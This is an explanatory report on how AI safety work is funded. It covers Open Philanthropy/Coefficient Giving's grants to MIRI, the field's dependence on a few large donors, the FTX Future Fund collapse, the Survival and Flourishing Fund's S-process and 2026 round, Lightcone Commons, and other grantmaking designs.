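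His opinion of MIRI rose too. In the longer account from Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the relevant issues than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He credited MIRI with fixing some of the problems he had described, especially its lack of focus, but did not say he had been wrong to raise them. He also put less weight on measurable feedback after reading about philanthropists who had achieved a great deal mainly through careful reasoning.

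That year Karnofsky called the cause an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and made it a major priority for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell Labs and later funded MIRI. His reversal deserves weight because he had argued the opposite in public and explained which of his predictions had failed. But the people he had once criticised had some influence on it. By 2016 he regarded effective altruists as Open Philanthropy's natural peer group, and he acknowledged that his growing trust in them and his new view of AI had influenced each other.

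### What funders ask for now

AI safety still has no equivalent of GiveWell, and large grantmakers judge a group's people and plans much as Karnofsky did in 2012. He also looked for expert endorsement, which is less useful to grantmakers now that many AI researchers take the risks seriously and a group's supporters may disagree about what to do.

Appeals have improved most in answering Karnofsky's question about what extra money would fund. Donors to Forethought's 2025 fundraiser could consider its planned expansion separately from the work that would happen anyway. In 2011, the Institute's staff had given Karnofsky almost no way to do this. Forethought still could not measure how much its research reduces any risk, so it would not have met GiveWell's original standard.

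## Dependence on a few very large donors

Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to fund MIRI. Four years later, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led, made its first grant to MIRI, and by 2020 it was paying about 60% of MIRI's budget. Some well-known groups depend even more heavily on Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since 2025.

### How a large grantmaker works with a nonprofit

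Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves, although they also run some open calls for proposals. A typical grant goes through five stages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*:

1. A grantmaker talks to a promising organisation and writes a short note for senior staff.
2. If they are interested, the grantmaker investigates for one to three months. This takes about 20 hours of the organisation's time and covers its plans, the problems it expects and what it would do with grants of different sizes.
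3. The grantmaker writes a fuller case, and senior staff usually decide within two weeks.
4. Coefficient recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That body makes legal checks. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this stage go ahead.
5. The grantmaker asks for news, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant is due for renewal.

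The AI teams now work faster than this. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation.

A grant for general support can pay for anything the organisation does, while a project grant pays for one piece of work. In 2018 MIRI received $150,000 for stipends and guidance for programmers thinking of moving into AI safety (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018), and it couldn't have used that money to hire a mathematician. General support lets a group change its plans without asking the funder, so the funder has to trust the group's judgement.

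Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, though written for a different cause, is the clearest public account of how grants end. One-off project grants usually can't be renewed. For other grants, staff aim to start the renewal review at least three months before the money runs out. They ask for a list of achievements, new goals and a budget no larger than the current one, though the group can also submit a bigger budget. If they decide not to renew, they often fund one more year at the same rate, but they don't promise to. Three months is short notice for an organisation with salaries to pay, so the extra year can determine whether it survives.

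### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million in five grants.

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining project |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |

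In 2016 Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it arranged an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five recent results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside reviewers assessed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

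Most reviewers thought the work was technically non-trivial but unimpressive. As a whole, the work seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work enough. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research, but Open Philanthropy had no better test.

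Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, and decided on $500,000 for one year. Part of the grant was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to make one. It also credited MIRI with explaining early on why an AI's goals might not match human values, and with bringing people into the field. But it believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

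Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signalled its attitude to MIRI. Other donors could therefore read the size of the grant as a rating. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest so far and said its growth plans still assumed continued support from others.

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI with a $3.75 million grant after one year, although it had not expected to reassess MIRI in depth for two. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in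 the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, so the grant depended to a large extent on one reviewer's opinion.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget if MIRI raised the rest elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that it usually stopped at half because a larger share could leave an organisation's funding "fragile".

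A committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants. Each member proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it wasn't giving these organisations as much oversight as it would like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was therefore relying on less research than it appeared.

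The 2020 grant and the unspent part of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60% of its expected budget for the next two years. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, up from about $2 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's share had passed the 50% mark it set in 2017. Without Open Philanthropy, MIRI would have had about $2.9 million a year from other supporters, more than it spent in 2016 but far too little for the staff it now planned to employ.

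The 2020 grant also shows how an intermediary can protect a charity when it loses a donor. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was due to supply $1.46 million of it. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders covered his share.

### How concentrated the money is now

Manifund lists 13 funders in its November 2026 directory. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

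| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

One measure of concentration takes every funder's share into account. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, then

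1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)

gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The answer is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. By this measure, 13 funders currently give the field about as much variety as three equal ones would.

These figures are rough because some money is counted twice between funders and some is missing. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if all of that were counted in 2025, Coefficient's share would still be 69%. The $409 million includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without it Coefficient's share would be 67%.

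The 2026 figures are less certain because they are forecasts. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. Coefficient itself reports over $1 billion for AI alone and lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million by September. If the $1 billion includes that $150 million, Coefficient's share of AI safety money falls to 50%. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. If its $250 million doesn't arrive in 2026, Coefficient's share rises to 62%.

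Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also personally put up $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

A single organisation can depend on one donor far more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI lists about $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts since 2022, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Without the gifts recorded in October 2026, which include Coefficient's latest grant of $22.7 million, the share would still be 93%. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and contract income, and doesn't give the amount of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower. Still, the other gifts with stated amounts total $2.2 million over almost four years, about a tenth of Coefficient's latest grant.

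Redwood Research also depends on a large donor. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes it as operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood expand.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have found a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, backed the Future Fund, which opened that February. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million within the year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. It was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigations of MIRI, was one of the five people who ran the fund.

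According to *Future Fund*, an effective altruist reference article, the Future Fund made around $100 million in grants. About $32 million went to AI safety by August 2022, including $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. In about six months, the fund gave AI safety roughly 70% as much as Open Philanthropy gave it in all of 2023.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. On the 10th, the fund's staff resigned in an open letter (Fortune, 2022). They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

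Some grantees also had to return money. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can often reclaim gifts it made in the previous two years if it was insolvent at the time, because it got nothing of equal value in return. FTX's administrators collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without suing them. They also wrote to many people who had received less than $50,000. Effective Ventures' American charity agreed to return more than $22 million, according to the discussion in *habryka's quick takes*. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, published a statement, *Funding from FTX*, about its grant.

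Suppose the fund had promised a research group $2 million and paid half, and the group had spent $600,000 on salaries by the time FTX failed. The group expected to have $1.4 million left to spend. If it had to return everything it had received, it would instead be $600,000 short, with staff still to pay. Other AI safety groups were looking for replacement money at the same time, and only a few large funders remained.

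The groups could hardly have detected the fraud, since professional investors missed it too. They could have limited the damage by waiting for payment before hiring, keeping reserves and drawing on more than one funder. But the Future Fund encouraged ambitious plans, and a group that planned cautiously might have lost its grant to a more ambitious one.

### The risks of relying on one funder

Coefficient is unlikely to run out of money in the same way. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more already in the couple's foundation. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. At that rate, the combined $21 billion would last about ten years even if it didn't grow and no other donor helped.

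A more likely risk is that the donors will change their minds. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas and take on no new causes (Berger, 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*). The areas it left made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, but a group that worked only in one of them could lose almost all its income.

Several donors can also lose money at once. Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years. One respondent shared an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but thought the true figure was higher. Another suggested that donations would matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.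 That may be right, but safety organisations would still have to pay their staff.

A dominant funder can also affect what people say and do while its funding continues. Open Philanthropy reported in *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* that it got little pushback by default and feared it was making mistakes that people didn't want to mention. Organisations sometimes changed their plans because of a passing remark by its staff, even when they had good reasons to think the idea was bad. Others put a lot of work into proposals after mistaking polite interest for encouragement. Open Philanthropy tried anonymous surveys, told its staff to ask directly for criticism, and required them to get approval before expressing strong interest in a project. These measures may help, but a group that gets most of its income from one funder still has an obvious reason to be careful about displeasing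 it.

Some groups believe their views have cost them money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and PauseAI US wants to halt the kind of work Anthropic does.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personal stake than others in the rivalry between AI companies. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Coefficient turns down many proposals it considers good, so a refusal alone is weak evidence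 of its motive.

Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in January 2026 is evidence against Elmore's accusation, because MIRI also wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. But he gave the money himself rather than through Coefficient, so the gift doesn't settle how Coefficient treats such groups. Transformer printed the accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder.

In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, citing public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Funders are entitled to make such decisions, but the decisions matter more in a field where a researcher has few other places to apply.

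A small circle of advisers can also share blind spots. Amodei took part in Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn, reviewed Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute and helped assess MIRI for the 2016 grant. His experience was useful, but if he had misunderstood MIRI's research, the mistake could have affected all three judgements. The advisers did not always agree, though, and Paul Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most hopeful about MIRI's work.

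The money can also become a political target. Smith reported that Coefficient's ties to effective altruism had helped make it a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI safety are overstated. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington can use large donations and that most of them think alike about tactics. If a lot of money visibly flows to so few groups, opponents will organise against it and politicians may avoid the subject. On this argument, finding more donors for the same groups wouldn't help much, and the field needs a wider range of groups to fund.

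### What large funders do well

No ordinary donor could have commissioned the 2016 review of MIRI. Even if its conclusions were wrong, the review gave smaller donors a free public account of the research's strengths and weaknesses. A large funder can also start an organisation at full size. Coefficient recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Without a funder that large, a dozen smaller ones would have had to agree on the same plan at the same time.

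Large grants also save charities time. MIRI's director in 2016, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves he wouldn't spend any more time on fundraising. A typical Coefficient investigation takes about 20 hours of a charity's time. A charity that needed eight funders, each requiring that much time, would spend 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

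In 2023, EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, set out to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. It did so even though its head, in *EA Funds organisational update*, expected it to spend much more of its time on fundraising and to reject promising applications for lack of money. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy supported the change.

Relying on one funder also leaves projects waiting for that funder's staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warned that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account. A second funder with its own staff could investigate groups that Coefficient hadn't reached.

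Open Philanthropy's old preference for providing no more than half of an organisation's funding was a sensible compromise. The main funder could do the detailed research, and the organisation would have some income left if that funder withdrew. This works only if the other donors decide independently, because those who give because the main funder does are likely to withdraw too. The limit can also hold back a good organisation that nobody else wants to support, which may be why Open Philanthropy was willing to exceed it for MIRI.

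### Newer funders

The number of substantial funders is growing. FAR.AI named five main supporters for the $30 million it secured in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it argued that varied funding protects its independence and helps it survive changes in any one funder's priorities. It didn't publish the individual amounts, so donors can't tell whether one of the five gave most of the money.

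In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to be spent over three to seven years through his GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. The fund gives up to about €17 million a year to individuals and young organisations. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to give a first response within 21 days.

The Astralis Foundation, which works from Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It also adds a different focus, concentrating on Europe and Asia, including China.

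Some older foundations have made smaller contributions. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. These grants are far smaller than Coefficient's, but Packard's money comes from the Hewlett-Packard computer fortune rather than the newer fortunes behind most AI safety grants.

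If Manifund's forecasts are right, funders other than Coefficient will give about $850 million in 2026, more than five times the $157 million listed for 2025. But a group that Coefficient rejects may still find it hard to apply elsewhere, because about three-quarters of the $850 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, none of which takes general applications.

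## How pooled funds, panels and advisers divide the money

Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, but most donors have no staff, so many let a fund, a panel of evaluators or an adviser choose their grants. The two largest panels, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, expect to direct a combined total of about $109 million in 2026, according to Manifund.

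### Why donors let others choose

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, estimates in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that a donor needs about 50 hours to read applications, question charities and choose a good set of grants. For someone giving $50,000, that is about an hour for every $1,000. He estimates that a donor who only wants to decide which evaluators to trust needs about 10 hours, and one who already trusts an evaluator needs two or three.

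Donors also lack knowledge. Applicants have reason to exaggerate, many of the best grants are small, and outsiders often can't tell how much more money an organisation could use. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz expects most new donors to be very busy, so they may struggle the most.

Charities save time too, because a single application can reach several funders. Lightcone Commons also imported applications that people had already written for the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a smaller scheme called grantmaking.ai.

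### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes most of its grants through the S-process (the S stands for simulation), which Habryka developed with Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The steps below follow the Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

1. Charities apply, and the funder agrees on a panel of evaluators, whom the Fund calls recommenders.
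2. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant receives more money.
3. The evaluators discuss the applicants and adjust their curves.
4. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing the value of letting that evaluator direct the next dollar.
5. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate how the money would be divided.
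6. The funder makes final adjustments and decides what to pay.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, equally, so each directs $150,000. A research lab, a training course and a campaign apply. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks the first dollar to each applicant would do, in arbitrary units.

| | Lab | Course | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 6 | 0 |
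| Omar | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Each value falls by one unit for every $20,000 that the applicant receives from anyone, until it reaches zero. In a simple version of the simulation, Ruth and Omar take turns giving a small sum to the applicant each thinks would use it best.

Ruth starts with the lab and Omar with the campaign. Once the campaign has $40,000, Omar thinks the next dollar would do as much good at the course, so he begins to fund both. When he and Ruth have each spent $120,000, the lab has $120,000, the campaign $80,000 and the course $40,000. Ruth now thinks the next dollar would do as much good at the course as at the lab, and Omar still thinks it would do equal good at the course and the campaign. They split the last $60,000 evenly among all three.

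| | Lab | Course | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ruth | $140,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| From Omar | $0 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $140,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The campaign receives $100,000 even though Ruth thinks it is worthless. The Fund intended this, and its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that excite all of them.

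Averaging the two evaluators' curves and dividing all $300,000 accordingly would give the lab $128,000, the course $84,000 and the campaign $88,000. The course would gain $24,000, although neither evaluator ranks it first. The Fund includes an average of this kind, called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, as an extra evaluator.

In 2025, three evaluators on one part of the panel recommended 97% of the $1.6 million for MIRI, most of which went to match its donors' gifts. Nearly three-quarters of the $919,000 for FAR.AI that year came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that FAR.AI had wider but milder support.

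The funder may also let a more trusted evaluator direct more of the money, which sometimes changes the result. If Ruth directed $240,000 and Omar $60,000, the lab would get $160,000, the course $80,000 and the campaign $60,000. But if Ruth directed $200,000 and Omar $100,000, every applicant would receive the same total as if each evaluator directed half, because Ruth would take over Omar's payments to the course.

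The same curves can show where more money would go. To help other donors find projects, the Fund simulated adding $5 million and $15 million to the round in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 of the first $5 million but only $150,000 of the next $10 million.

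### Speculation grants

The main round happens only once a year, which is too slow for a charity about to run out of money, so about 40 people, called speculators, can approve grants at any time. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began.

A speculation grant works as an advance on the amount recommended in the main round. In 2025 the AI Policy Institute received a $200,000 speculation grant. Its total recommendation in the main round was $1,635,000, so it was due another $1,435,000. The Secure AI Project received $520,000 early, but its final recommendation was only $383,000. The Fund treated the $137,000 difference as additional funding it had already paid.

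Speculators also act as a first filter. A charity that wins a speculation grant is guaranteed consideration in the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add applications without one, but even a charity with plenty of savings has good reason to seek a speculator's support. Habryka dropped this filter when he designed Lightcone Commons.

### The 2026 round

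In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn agreed to pay $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round.

Six evaluators worked on the Main Track and three on each of two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness. Liron Shapira, a Main Track evaluator, described the specialised tracks in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). Freedom Track evaluators look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority and protect individual liberties. Fairness Track evaluators look for ways to give more power to people who have little and to resist monopolies in AI.

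| Recommended by | Fund's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10 million to $20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $2 million to $4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2 million to $4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None given | $10.40 million |

Three Freedom Track evaluators therefore directed about half the money. Evaluators on any track can support any eligible application, so this money didn't have to go to projects about freedom. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the tracks together.

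The total was more than twice the top of the Fund's estimate. The Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that it has spent more than it predicted in every main round since the second half of 2022. Charities welcome the extra money but can't count on it when they plan.

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the evaluators, criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) before the funders had made their decisions. He complained of long applications, faulty software and a five-month wait between the deadline and the results. The Fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, which allowed nine minutes for each of about 200 applications. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, replied that evaluators had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50. Spending all 30 hours on those 50 would have allowed 36 minutes each, whereas Coefficient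 usually takes one to three months to investigate a grant.

Stein-Perlman also thought that some evaluators misunderstood their own curves. One had entered curves implying that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. An evaluator who thought the criticism might refer to him said the figure made more sense in context but otherwise endorsed the post. Such mistakes are hard for a funder to spot because the software produces an exact sum for each charity, however carelessly the evaluators drew their curves.

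There was also a dispute over who could stop a grant. SFC can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and it doesn't want to recommend work that would "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. According to the Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), these opinions weren't binding, but SFC had at first wrongly told speculators and evaluators that the group could veto grants.

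SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for that mistake. He also acknowledged that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not made some of the grants they recommended. The outside organisations may know the field well, but their role raises a question of fairness because they were giving private opinions on organisations that could compete with them for money. The Fund had recommended grants to three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, in 2025.

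A third dispute followed the results. On 3 October, three days after announcing its recommendations, the Fund publicly withdrew John Wentworth's because of his public statements. He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders cancelled the rest. The Fund had warned that details might change, so a charity that hires staff as soon as it appears on the list takes a risk.

### Other ways to divide the money

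Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, keeps the main idea of the S-process but lets any approved funder join or leave before the final decisions. Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much each project should get before the next one becomes a better use of money. Funders can rank evaluators in the same way, or choose projects themselves.

Funders who want the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $2 million would give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. The first pays about $66,700 in total and the second about $83,300. Sharing the cost this way gives them less reason to wait for each other to pay, although a funder could still save money by hiding its interest in a project that others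 are likely to fund.

At the end of a round, funders commit to paying within two months, and Habryka bars anyone who misses that deadline from future rounds. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round, which it expected to total about $45 million. Habryka had predicted $15 million to $25 million at the launch.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they rely on. An evaluator who directs $1 million therefore earns $20,000. In *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026), an evaluator explains that the fee pays for his time and for research by others. But it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders to give more through them, even when a funder would do better to wait.

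The table compares Lightcone Commons with other funds that give to many small projects.

| Fund | Who decides | Usual wait | What the fund reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 12 evaluators, then the funders | Five months | Most grants, with the sum each track recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, alone or through evaluators | Two months at first | Applications and most evaluations to funders; a public report |
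| Transformative AI Fund | One head and two part-time advisers | Six to eight weeks | No grants by 1 November 2026 |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | Days | Proposals and grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A staff of about one | No open applications | Only some of its grants |
| BlueDot's rapid grants | BlueDot's staff | Five days on average | Running total of its grants |

The Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, started in 2017. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants, until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. When it closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. They put about $2.8 million towards existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $900,000 to the new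 fund. Donors can't yet judge the new fund's choices, and the old fund's last narrative account of its grants covered the period to March 2024.

Each Manifund regrantor decides alone which projects to fund. A regrantor who already knows an applicant can act within days and back an unusual idea that a committee might reject. But nobody else checks whether the regrantor is favouring friends or has missed a warning sign. Manifund publishes proposals and grants, so outsiders can at least raise objections. In the first ten months of 2026, about 167 projects received an average of roughly $42,000 each through the platform.

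The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is also quick but much less open. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has made more than 150 grants. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47 million, but can match only 9% of that to particular grants. Secrecy can be useful if a grant is politically sensitive, but it leaves donors relying almost entirely on Zhang's judgement.

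BlueDot Impact makes the smallest grants. Applicants for its rapid grants spend about 15 minutes on a form and can receive up to $20,000. By November 2026 BlueDot had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants across its rapid and career programmes, an average of about $7,200. A long investigation of a grant that size would often cost more than it saved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant in 2026 was about $549,000, which justifies far more care.

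Quick grants can also attract dishonest applicants. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, suspected that the field was returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. He wanted a shared way to report people who cause problems, but worried that it might discourage others from speaking freely. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suggested an "AI safety court" to judge such allegations. Without some shared system, an applicant whom one regrantor has caught lying can apply to another.

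### Advisers to wealthy donors

People who give very large sums can get individual advice. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies and recommends grants for donors who give at least $1 million a year. Its private funds accept donors who give more than $100,000. Coefficient Giving seeks partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists. The Swiss funder Macroscopic may advise people who want to give over $1 million to causes it supports.

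These services offer little to ordinary donors. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to anyone. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each.

An adviser's interests can differ from the donor's. Longview both recommends grants and runs funds, so it has a reason to rate its own funds highly. Coefficient wants partners to support projects its staff have found, but a partner who pays for a grant Coefficient would have made anyway mainly frees Coefficient's money for something else. Advisers also need to keep their clients, which makes it awkward to tell a donor that a favourite project is poor. Advisers who specialise in AI safety are also unlikely to recommend giving to other causes, such as mosquito nets.

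Coefficient has tried to remove one financial conflict of interest. It and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, so they don't profit if the AI policies they support raise the value of those companies. The other conflicts remain, so donors still have reason to ask which options an adviser rejected and to get a second opinion on large grants.

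### Which design chooses best

Most evidence on this question is participants' opinion. Stein-Perlman guessed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Fund three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked far more than the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. Their accounts are good evidence of how rushed the work was, but neither writer measured what the grants achieved.

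Stein-Perlman sees advantages in a foundation with permanent staff, who can follow a charity from year to year, discuss private matters, coordinate with other funders and push a project to change its plans. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends pushing for such changes when the grantmaker understands the subject well. Habryka replied in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that rival evaluators criticise each other's work, while a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to the funder. Both arguments are plausible, but a funder with little time probably gains most from open disagreement, because it can reveal weak reasoning that the funder would otherwise miss.

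The available figures mostly show that judges agree. Among charities that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, about 91% of the money that speculators had already paid out fell within the amounts that evaluators later recommended. This suggests that fast decisions needn't differ much from slow ones, but both groups could have made the same mistakes. Some people also work for more than one fund. Lightcone Commons' evaluators include Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who both evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Approval from several funds may therefore reflect the opinions of the same few people.

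In 2026 grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but only 33 received money. Comparing those 33 with the other 58 endorsed projects in a few years could show whether the final choice had picked out better work, although the money itself would have given the funded projects an advantage.

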